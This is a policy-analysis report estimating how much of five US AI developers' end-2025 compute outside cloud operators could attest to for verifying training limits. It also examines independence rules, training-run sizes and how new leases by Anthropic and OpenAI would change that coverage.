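Neither extreme is likely. A value has a 5% chance of falling beyond each end of its 90% interval, so if the five errors were independent, the chance of all five being that large and pushing the result toward a given extreme would be about one in three million. Treating the errors as independent and roughly lognormal (a common shape for quantities that can't fall below zero) gives a 90% range of about 39% to 56%.

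But the errors aren't fully independent. Epoch AI starts its Anthropic estimate from a number supplied by OpenAI, and assumes the same mix of Nvidia chips as in its OpenAI model. Its estimates for DeepMind and MSL both depend on a guess about how long it takes to put new chips into use. If the two renters' errors always moved together, and the three owners' errors did too, the range would widen to about 35% to 60%.

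Adding medians also introduces a small error because some of the intervals are lopsided. DeepMind's, for example, extends 966,000 H100e above its median but only 575,000 below. When several such estimates are added, the median of the total is higher than the sum of their medians. Here the total would be closer to 6.2 million and coverage closer to 47%. That correction is tiny compared with the intervals. Reporting coverage as 47.9% would be a more serious mistake, because the intervals are too wide to justify that precision. It is fair to say that coverage is about half, and probably between 35% and 60%.

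### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps Epoch AI's medians. The total is 6.13 million H100e, so every 100,000 H100e that gains or loses an outside operator changes coverage by about 1.6 percentage points.

| Assumption | Covered H100e | Total H100e | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 2.93 million | 6.13 million | 48% |
| Count the 91,000 H100e that Meta rents | 3.02 million | 6.13 million | 49% |
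| Treat Project Rainier's Indiana campus as unseen | 2.46 million | 6.13 million | 40% |
| Move about 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1 from owned to rented | 3.23 million | 6.13 million | 53% |
| Include OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers | 3.37 million | 6.56 million | 51% |
| Leave out Claude models that clouds run for their own customers | 2.70 to 2.81 million | 5.89 to 6.01 million | 46% to 47% |
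| Add 1 million unseen H100e for missing developers | 2.93 million | 7.13 million | 41% |
| Divide by all working AI compute in the world | 2.93 million | 16 million | 18% |

Meta's rented chips make little difference to the share covered because most of its cloud contracts had barely started. Counting them raises the covered compute but not the total, since they are already part of MSL's 996,000. Epoch AI's interval for them runs from zero to 279,000, and the high end would bring coverage to only 52%.

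The Indiana row shows how much the covered share depends on one campus. Leaving the campus out would be right if AWS could not produce the records a promise required, for example because it had deleted its network data, but not simply because the campus serves one customer.

An analyst who read "dedicated" as "unseen" would also exclude the Canton campus in Mississippi, Abilene and the chips that OpenAI rents directly from CoreWeave. Coverage would fall to about 30%. If Microsoft's servers for OpenAI are dedicated too, it would fall to about 8%, a loss of five-sixths of the covered compute. This reading would be a mistake because "dedicated" describes only who the customer is, and an outside company probably bills for the chips in all these places.

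Colossus 1 shows that the owned share can fall. SpaceX leased the site to Anthropic in May 2026, so that row takes the end-2025 total and applies the lease as if it had already been in effect. Coverage rises by five points because SpaceX, which still runs the chips, becomes an outside host. The gain would disappear if SpaceX took the chips back for its own models, or if the independence test disqualified a host that competes with its tenant.

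### Models that the clouds sell

The two rows about cloud companies' own customers deal with an inconsistency in the starting estimate. Epoch AI's figures include the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's Claude models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for that compute, but they probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

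Including Microsoft's chips adds them to both the covered compute and the total. The table uses 25% of OpenAI's fleet, which is now a high estimate from Epoch AI. In May, 25% was Epoch AI's main guess and 50% was its upper limit. At 50%, coverage would be 54%.

The amount to remove for Anthropic may be larger than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that sales of Claude through the cloud companies were roughly $1 billion in 2025, and inferred that these sales took about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the sales at $2.16 billion, or 47% of the year's revenue, based on Anthropic's filing. By Epoch AI's reasoning, doubling the sales would raise the share of compute to near 20%, though some customers may have paid through a cloud company for a service that Anthropic ran itself. The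 table covers both possibilities, and the results differ by only one percentage point.

Including these chips can make a scheme for checking research and training look more complete than it is, because the developers may be unable to move them to research.

### What the independence test could remove

So far, every outside operator has been counted as independent, including Amazon and Google, which own part of Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation that Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. Amazon could therefore attest under a rule that barred anyone with more than 10% of the tenant, but not if the limit were 5%.

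The wording of such a rule could matter as much as the percentage. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the filings of its partners. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, under ownership caps of 12% and 14.99% respectively. The prospectus's sections on major holders and related parties are based on voting shares, so neither company's stake appears there. An attestation scheme that defined related parties the same way would classify both companies as unrelated to Anthropic.

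Amazon values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, most of it in notes that can convert into shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over about ten years. Amazon could therefore lose more on its investment than it expects Anthropic to pay for computing.

The cloud companies also take a fee when they sell Claude, and sales through them made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic itself calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". An independence rule has to say which of these ties disqualifies a host, because a rule against all of them would leave very little:

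| Hosts barred from attesting | Coverage left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Amazon | 28% to 42% |
| Amazon and Google | About 28% |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 6% to 28%, probably near the low end |
| The same three, plus Oracle and CoreWeave | Close to zero if Microsoft runs the rest of OpenAI's fleet |

The Amazon row is a range because Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it gets from each supplier. Its prospectus names the types of chip Anthropic uses but, as Tom's Hardware notes, gives no percentages or gigawatts. The prospectus also doesn't break down AWS spending by chip.

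Epoch AI's model gives a rough lower limit on how much of Anthropic's compute Amazon supplied. It estimates that Trainium2, which Amazon designs and hosts, accounts for 35% to 70% of Anthropic's power, or 363,000 to 727,000 H100e at the model's median power and efficiency. Removing that compute leaves coverage of 36% to 42%. But Amazon also rents Anthropic an unknown number of Nvidia chips. If Amazon supplied all of Anthropic's compute, excluding Amazon would leave only OpenAI's 28%. Google certainly supplied some, so the true coverage is above 28%.

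Contract values can't substitute for the missing data on compute, because they are mostly for chips that Anthropic doesn't have yet and cover periods ranging from a few years to ten. Amazon's $110 billion is about 14% of the roughly $800 billion in deals that Tom's Hardware adds up, but Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.

Company filings don't even give a complete list of suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both companies named each other in their filings in only four cases. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but that tie appears only in Akamai's filings. Anthropic's tie to CoreWeave appears only in press releases and an investor presentation. An auditor who built a list of hosts from Anthropic's prospectus would miss both companies.

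For OpenAI, the uncertainty is mostly about Microsoft. Abilene and the direct CoreWeave lease account for 375,000 to 405,000 H100e, or 6% to 7% of the five developers' total. If Microsoft runs everything else and can't attest, only that 6% to 7% is covered. Coverage rises by 1.6 percentage points for every 100,000 H100e that other, independent companies run instead. OpenAI's filing for a share offering is still confidential, so there is no public prospectus to check.

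A strict independence rule would also exclude Oracle and CoreWeave, and would probably be a mistake. A scheme could instead count financially tied operators if the auditor receives their raw records, and apply the independence test mainly to the auditor.

### Which total to divide by

Dividing by the world's compute gives a much lower share. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2.93 million H100e is 18% of the 16 million or 24% of the 12 million.

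The 18%, unlike the 48%, is the share of the world's working AI chips that a scheme aimed at these two developers would reach. The other 82% isn't necessarily hidden, because much of it belongs to cloud companies that bill somebody for it. Comparing against the world total is useful if the worry is that a developer might secretly rent more chips under another name. It is misleading for a promise among five developers, because chips that run search engines and advertising then count as a gap in the scheme.

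Using ownership data can cause the opposite error. The hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's AI compute can't be used as the share of frontier compute covered, because it comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), which "tracks ownership, not usage". The three hyperscalers other than Google and Meta owned about 7 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic used from all their suppliers.

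Correcting for developers outside the five is harder. Epoch AI has published no estimate of the compute that Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese labs use for frontier work, so the amounts here are illustrative. Adding 1 million H100e for these companies would lower coverage to 41%, and adding 2 million would lower it to 36%.

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If that was also true at the end of 2025, less than 4.8 million of the 16 million working H100e were abroad, which is a loose upper limit on the unseen frontier compute there. Counting all 4.8 million as unseen frontier compute would cut coverage to about 27%, but much of it must belong to other countries and be used for other work. The limit also excludes any chips that Chinese developers rented inside the United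 States.

Revenue suggests that the Chinese labs have smaller fleets. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This is some evidence that they need less compute to serve customers, but it is weak evidence about training, which a developer can pay for from other business. The 48% therefore applies only to the compute available to five US developers at the end of 2025, before any test of independence or willingness to take part.

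## From share of compute to coverage of the largest training runs

Outside companies run about 48% of the five developers' compute, but their share of the largest training runs could be higher or lower, because a developer chooses where each run goes and even a very large run needs only part of its fleet. The share also varies widely by developer. Outside companies run nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute and very little of the other three's. They could probably count every chip in an OpenAI run, but none of the chips in a run that Google DeepMind carries out in its parent's data centers.

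So an analyst needs to measure run coverage separately from compute coverage. Run coverage is the share of training runs above a chosen size for which outside parties could attest to all the compute used. The two measures can differ widely, and one can change without the other.

### How little of a fleet one run needs

The length of a run follows from the formula for compute, rearranged:

days = operations ÷ (H100e × peak operations per second × utilization × 86,400)

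An H100 can perform at most $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The usual assumption of 35% is at the top of this range, so it gives the shortest training time. The table shows how long a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take at each end of the range.

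| H100e used | About the size of | Days at 35% utilization | Days at 15% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 67 | 156 |
| 100,000 | 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 33 | 78 |
| 255,000 | Abilene at the end of 2025 | 13 | 31 |
| 470,000 | Project Rainier's Indiana campus at the end of 2025 | 7 | 17 |

OpenAI's whole fleet could have performed $10^{26}$ operations in about two days. Similarly, Epoch AI says a developer with 1 million H100e could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, an older model.

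The same arithmetic shows how much compute can go unreported before a scheme could miss a large training run. To finish $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days at 35% utilization, a developer needs about 37,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the 6.13 million that the five developers had at the end of 2025. A scheme with 99% compute coverage would leave out about 61,000 H100e. If one developer had all of those chips, it could finish the run in 55 days.

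The higher the limit on training runs, the more compute can go unattested without being enough to exceed it. A run of $10^{27}$ operations in 90 days needs about 372,000 H100e, which is 21% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet and hard to overlook. Partial coverage is therefore much more useful for a promise about the very largest runs than for one with a limit of $10^{26}$ operations.

These times depend on how the developer trains. Denain and Wu use a higher peak, $1.513 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, for the one model in their sample whose developer trained it at 8-bit precision. At that speed, 50,000 H100e would take 44 days instead of 67. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, lengthens the time because the model spends much of it producing answers, which lowers utilization. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5–20% for this stage in their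 main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, the same chips would need 234 days. An auditor who assumes 35% throughout would overstate the operations in a run that relied heavily on reinforcement learning. For a ceiling, overstating is safer than understating, but it could lead to false alarms.

### How developers divide their compute

Most of a developer's compute doesn't go to the training run that produces a named model. The best evidence is for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports of documents it showed investors. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumes the period was two years, which means OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. On that assumption, research and development (R&D) accounted for about $5 billion, or nearly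 three-quarters of total compute spending.

Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI's final training runs cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into dollars. The final runs cost OpenAI roughly $500 million in total, a tenth of its spending on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

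The result for one company in one year might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. About 40% of MiniMax's training compute went to one video model, whose cost is very uncertain.

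The figures cover only three companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are not among them. They also measure spending, while a limit on training would probably be set in operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs must account for a larger share of operations than of spending. But their share of operations would have to be several times their share of spending for final runs to make up most of OpenAI's R&D compute.

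The split between R&D and inference also changes quickly, and in different directions at different companies, so an auditor can't apply last year's ratio to this year's cloud bill. OpenAI's R&D share fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's rose from at least half in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later.

### Matching the measure to the promise

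The 48% figure is a suitable measure for a promise about total compute. Every chip-hour counts equally toward the total, whatever the developer uses it for and wherever the chip is, so a scheme that covers about half the chips lets an auditor check about half the total. The uncovered half still matters, but the auditor knows how large it is.

A promise about research is harder to check because the host's bill combines research with inference. With an even split, OpenAI would have had about 870,000 H100e for each at the end of 2025. If it moved a tenth of its fleet from serving users to research, its research compute would rise by 20%, but its hosts' invoices would stay the same. The 174,000 H100e it moved could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 19 days. To notice the change, the hosts would need job records or network data from the whole fleet, and they would have to agree on what counts as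 research. Research is especially hard to identify when it involves reinforcement learning, because a model generating answers to learn from may look much like one answering customers.

A promise about individual training runs concerns the smallest share of the compute. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, they took about 5% of its total compute. In principle, a scheme could cover 95% of OpenAI's compute and miss all of its final training runs.

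The 10% figure also excludes the runs that would be most important to detect under such a promise. It includes only models that OpenAI released or announced, so a large model kept inside the company would be counted under other R&D. An auditor checking a limit on training would therefore have to search the whole R&D half of the fleet for any job above the limit, whether or not it led to a product.

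A limit on final runs can also miss an acceleration in research. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but that the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Rivals worried about progress in general would probably care more about R&D compute than about final runs. To check it, they would need high compute coverage and a way to separate research from inference.

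### Where developers trained recent models

The best-documented recent run produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In November, Oracle said that OpenAI had trained the model at Oracle's Abilene campus, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. OpenAI had already described the run as its largest yet, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That site must have been Abilene, since Stargate's other two Texas sites weren't running in July.

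Oracle's statement resembles an attestation in that a host named a customer's training run and its location. But Oracle was reassuring investors about its finances at the time, and it gave no dates, chip-hours or operation counts. It may also have been repeating what OpenAI had announced in September, so the statement isn't evidence that Oracle could have identified the run from its own records.

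Astra's size is less certain than its location. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips and declined to discuss the model's internal details. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, the Nvidia CEO also said the run used more than 100,000 chips and identified them as Grace Blackwell. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100e, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for one pair of Abilene's buildings. At 35% utilization, they would perform $10^{26}$ operations in 13 days and about $6.8 \times 10^{26}$ in 90 days, though none of the three companies gave the length of the run in these statements.

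Before Astra, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on April 29, reports this and states that the site uses GB200 systems and runs on Oracle's cloud service, so the tenant itself has confirmed that Oracle is the cloud operator. The size of the GPT-5.5 run was limited because only the first two buildings were working at the time, with about 15% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet.

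Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster used to train GPT-4.5, an earlier model, from satellite images and an outside analysis of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. If OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s there for 90 to 165 days at 35% utilization, it performed between $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and $4.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

GPT-4.5's training run took up a much larger share of OpenAI's fleet than Astra's probably did. Epoch AI's year-end estimates imply that OpenAI had about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, so GPT-4.5 would have used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. Astra's 253,000 H100e would have been 15% of the fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share by the time of the run. Two runs are too few to show that the share is falling, though, and Epoch AI finds that the compute in frontier training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, at least as fast as OpenAI's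 fleet.

The evidence for Anthropic's Claude models is less specific. Amazon says that Anthropic trains and runs Claude models on Project Rainier, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it used more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Neither company ties a named model to a site in these statements. A million of these chips equal a little over half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, so much of the training could have happened elsewhere. AWS very likely hosted at least some of the work on recent Claude models, but these statements don't establish that it hosted all of the work on any one model.

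For the other three developers, the most useful clue to where they train is who owns their chips. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its own Colossus 2 campus, according to its prospectus. Ownership suggests that DeepMind trains Gemini in Google's data centers and that Meta trains its Muse models mainly in its own, but this doesn't rule out a run on rented chips.

| Model | Likely training site | Basis | Outside cloud operator |
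|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Goodyear, Arizona | Epoch AI's estimate | Microsoft |
| GPT-5.5 | Abilene, Texas | OpenAI's statement | Oracle |
| GPT-6 Astra | Abilene, Texas | Statements by Oracle and OpenAI | Oracle |
| Recent Claude models | Project Rainier, for at least part of the work | Statements by Amazon and Anthropic, without naming a model's site | AWS, for that part |
| Grok 5 | Colossus 2, near Memphis | SpaceX's prospectus | None |
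| Gemini models | Google's data centers | Chip ownership only | Probably none |
| Muse models | Mostly Meta's data centers | Chip ownership only | Probably none |

Counting only each developer's latest model, run coverage is roughly two in five, or 40%, if outside hosts handled all of Claude's training. This is close to the 48% for compute, but mostly by coincidence. With five runs, the result can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. If Meta trained its next model on the 91,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates it was renting at the end of 2025, run coverage would rise from 40% to 60%. Those chips could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 37 days, but they add only about 1.5 percentage points to compute coverage.

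Neither percentage is enough for an agreement among rival developers, because each developer wants to know about all the others. A complete record of Astra's training, for example, contains no information about Grok 5. A scheme should therefore report coverage for each developer before it reports an average.

### What "trained at Abilene" leaves out

A developer can truthfully say where it trained a model and still omit much of the computing behind it. "Training" can mean pre-training, reinforcement learning or both. Denain and Wu include both in a final run, but exclude the earlier experiments and generation of synthetic data. In April, OpenAI didn't specify which stages of GPT-5.5's training took place at Abilene.

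Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Those supervising models also need chips, which may not be in the same buildings as the chips training Astra. Brockman said that much of Astra's compute went to safety and alignment work. A promise to limit the operations used to train a model therefore has to specify whether supervision and safety work count. Otherwise Oracle and OpenAI could honestly give an auditor different totals for the same run.

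An estimate of a training run's compute also has to exclude the site's other work. *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's early work at Abilene, on the first chips Oracle delivered, included both training and inference. Multiplying the campus's chips by the days between two dates would therefore give an upper limit on the compute used for a training run.

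Oracle is well placed to produce a better estimate than a ceiling, because it should have access to the necessary network records. Oracle says that its own networking product, Zettascale10, is the "fabric" connecting the Abilene cluster, and that it designed the product for large training jobs on campuses within a two-kilometer radius. For a run that stays on one campus, with one operator and one network, a single host's records could cover most of what an auditor needs.

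### Work that spans several sites and suppliers

Developers routinely spread their work over several sites and suppliers, mostly because no single supplier can give them enough chips soon enough. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware. It also describes having "workloads spread across a range of chips" as a deliberate strategy. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* counts six partners in the company's computing commitments. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a long list of hosts as a warning sign.

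A cluster spread across several sites can still have a single operator. AWS runs the service at all of Project Rainier's data centers, so it could combine its own records and attest to the whole cluster. A landlord or utility at one of those data centers would see only that site.

When several operators host the work, none of them can see all of it. AWS can count Anthropic's Trainium chips but not the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google, and Google has the reverse problem. Each company could sign an accurate statement about its own part, but the promise concerns the total, so an auditor has to combine the statements. Unless the list of hosts is complete, the sum is only a minimum.

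To combine their reports, the hosts would also have to report on the same dates and convert their chips to the same unit. Using one utilization figure for every type of chip would be less accurate than measuring it, because a job may reach 35% of peak speed on one kind of chip and much less on another. If the limit applies to single runs, the reports also need a shared label for each job, so that an auditor can tell whether two hosts were working on the same model. The developer has to supply that label, because only the developer can see the whole job. The auditor can then check the developer's account against the hosts' records, which show whether each host supplied the listed chips on the listed dates.

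## How leases and chip purchases now being signed would change coverage

The 48% estimate describes the end of 2025, when cloud companies owned almost every chip that OpenAI and Anthropic used. Both developers have since signed contracts for far more compute, most of which isn't running yet. Under some of these contracts, a cloud company will run the chips. Under others, the developer rents a building from one company and chips from another, and may run the chips itself. If it does, no outside company could count its chip-hours, even though the developer owns neither the building nor the chips.

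### Who would run the chips under Anthropic Direct

The largest plan of this kind is Anthropic Direct, which Anthropic describes in its prospectus. Under the plan, Anthropic leases chips directly and hosts them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The first site began operating in 2026.

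Anthropic won't be the legal owner of most of the chips. According to newmoney's *Anthropic*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, an investment vehicle called Big Sky agreed in June to buy the first batch, about 875,000 TPUs that need nearly 1 GW and will go to four data centers. The investment firm Apollo manages Big Sky, and Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, supports it financially. Anthropic will lease the chips for about $7.2 billion a year and can buy them after five years for a nominal $95, so it is in effect buying them in installments. Big Sky therefore has little reason to monitor the chips' workloads.

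Big Sky could still help an auditor. A lender normally wants to know how many chips secure its loan and where they are. An inventory of those chips would give the auditor an upper bound on Anthropic's compute at those sites and make it harder for Anthropic to leave a site off a list. It wouldn't show how many hours the chips ran.

It is less clear who runs the control plane, the software that assigns and monitors servers. Anthropic names Fluidstack, a neocloud, as a provider of data center development and operations services. "Operations" could include running that software, or it could mean only maintaining the cooling and replacing broken servers. The Financial Times describes the chips as ones Anthropic itself will control, which suggests that Fluidstack has the narrower job.

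Anthropic also has its own orchestration layer, software that decides which workloads run on which chips. This is weak evidence about Direct, because Anthropic uses the same software across its cloud providers, and those companies still run the servers. Direct is probably a leased building with the developer's own chips in it. But if Fluidstack can start, stop and reassign the servers, it is an outside cloud operator, and the compute stays covered.

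### Which total to use

Press figures for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion because they come from different drafts of the prospectus and count different things. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the lowest figure, from a confidential September draft that covered six partners. Forlini's $542–567 billion combines $417 billion of compute deals with $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Tom's Hardware added up the deals Anthropic named in October and got $782–807 billion, but that sum mixes guaranteed minimums with maximums and estimates.

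The most complete figure is the $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, that Anthropic disclosed on November 10. Only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the money may never be spent. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The $900.9 billion excludes the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031.

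At the end of June, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, alongside $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments. Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap, so an analyst can't simply add them. Not every lease is part of Direct, since accountants may also treat a reserved cluster at a cloud company as a lease.

The rent on the chips themselves is more useful for estimating coverage. Forlini puts it at $125.2 billion over five years, while Tom's Hardware and Reuters give $161.2 billion. The $36 billion difference is exactly five years of rent on Big Sky's chips at $7.2 billion a year, so Forlini's figure probably covers only the later batch, about 3.5 GW of TPUs that Anthropic agreed to lease from Broadcom. The higher figure would cover both batches, or about 4.5 GW. That is more than three times the power of Anthropic's fleet at the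 end of 2025.

The $161.2 billion is 18% of the $900.9 billion, but that isn't a reliable estimate of Direct's share of Anthropic's compute, because the price per gigawatt varies between contracts. The Financial Times estimates that the leased TPUs will cost about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, while Evercore ISI, an investment bank, puts the price of SpaceX's capacity under the first rental agreement at about $30 billion. The SpaceX price includes buildings and electricity, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, weighting clusters by contract value would count a gigawatt at SpaceX about four times as heavily as a gigawatt of Direct, which weighting them by power avoids.

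### The sites under construction

Anthropic has about a dozen data centers under construction in North America, according to newmoney. One is River Bend in Louisiana, where Hut 8 is building 245 MW of computing capacity. Fluidstack leases the campus on Anthropic's behalf, and Hut 8 plans to hand over the first hall in spring 2027. At Epoch AI's average power use for recent TPUs, River Bend would hold about 245,000 H100e, enough to perform $10^{26}$ operations in two weeks at 35% utilization. If Hut 8 is only the landlord, it could measure the campus's power use but couldn't tell whether a run of that size had taken place.

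ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic leased a 401 MW campus in Kentucky for 20 years from TeraWulf, another former miner. The first phase is due in the second half of 2027. TeraWulf left a joint venture with Fluidstack at the same time, so Fluidstack may have no role in Kentucky, and the answer for River Bend may not apply to every Direct site.

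Anthropic and Fluidstack announced their first sites in November 2025, as part of a $50 billion plan. TeraWulf is still building a data center for Anthropic in upstate New York, where it has had to compete with a football stadium project for electricians, according to The Indian Express. A third former miner, Riot Platforms, agreed in August 2026 to lease Anthropic 191 MW for 20 years (ServerNews, *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic*, 2026).

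In the same month, Anthropic announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. They are setting up a company, Theseus Infrastructure, to "develop, operate and lease" data centers for Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus, and Anthropic will be its anchor tenant. The partners gave no sites, sums, capacity or dates (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*). Theseus would probably be a site operator, since its stated business is data center infrastructure. Without a site or an opening date, it does not yet change a forecast of coverage.

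The three leases with published capacities (River Bend, Kentucky and Riot) total 837 MW. A dozen sites of the same average size would hold about 3.3 GW, less than the 4.5 GW of TPUs that Anthropic has agreed to lease. Anthropic therefore needs larger sites or more of them, and some of the chips may come online later than planned.

Power could also be harder for outsiders to measure at these sites. Some of the planned sites rely on their own gas generators, which bypass the utility's meter. Reuters' *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* relays a report that Anthropic has secured 1.7 GW of such generators, though Reuters couldn't verify it. But Anthropic pays the fuel costs at some sites, so a fuel supplier's bills could give an auditor a rough independent check.

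### OpenAI's Ohio lease

OpenAI's largest new lease is for a campus in Ohio on the site of a former uranium processing plant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the lease runs for 20 years and that SB Energy will own and operate the campus. SB Energy develops data centers and power plants, so "operate" most naturally means running the building and its power. The lease doesn't establish who will own the chips or run the control plane. If OpenAI hires a cloud company to run them, as it does at Abilene, the campus will be covered. If OpenAI runs them itself, SB Energy could attest to little more than power.

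The headline figure of 10 GW refers to new energy infrastructure, and construction will continue through 2032. Only 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028. If OpenAI's fleet reaches 12 GW by then, Ohio will account for less than 7% of it, so who operates the site will hardly change OpenAI's coverage by the end of that year.

It could matter much more for a limit on single training runs. At OpenAI's end-2025 average of about 890 H100e per megawatt, 800 MW would power 712,000 H100e, enough to perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than five days. Newer chips would take less time.

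OpenAI's other plans could raise or lower the share of its compute that cloud providers could attest to. It has a contract with TensorWave, a neocloud that rents out AMD's chips. If TensorWave runs the chips as a normal cloud service, that compute will have an outside operator. Press reports have described OpenAI as shifting from building its own data centers to renting them, and the Ohio lease is consistent with those reports. In November 2026, however, OpenAI referred to campuses that it owns and operates.

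These accounts may concern different sites. They may also concern different layers, because a developer can own a building and still pay a cloud company to run the chips inside it. A developer may also rent an empty hall and fill it with chips that it runs itself. An analyst therefore can't tell from the word "own" or "rent" alone whether any of OpenAI's compute is covered.

### Why developers are making these deals

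Cost is probably Anthropic's strongest motive. About half of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to rented cloud capacity, including the SpaceX deals, according to newmoney. An investor briefed on forecasts by Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading Anthropic's share offering, expects Anthropic to start cutting its SpaceX rental in the second half of 2027. Data centers like River Bend would take over some of that work.

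The former miners can also provide capacity faster because they already have land and power connections, while the established clouds have long queues. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic buys chips and cooling equipment itself so that the companies running the sites can install them sooner. Anthropic originally wanted larger sites but will now consider ones as small as 50 MW.

These deals also let the developers use other companies' money. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 because its landlords and lenders pay for most of the construction and hardware. Larger companies help secure the financing. Google guarantees the leases of sites that will hold TPUs, and Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company will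 buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the equipment raises less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will cover the difference.

The guarantees make companies that might otherwise attest to compute less independent. Google already owns shares in Anthropic, and under these leases it could also owe a landlord money if Anthropic got into financial trouble. Nvidia would have a similar interest in OpenAI's financial health, which would matter if someone proposed using Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence data to check the Ohio site.

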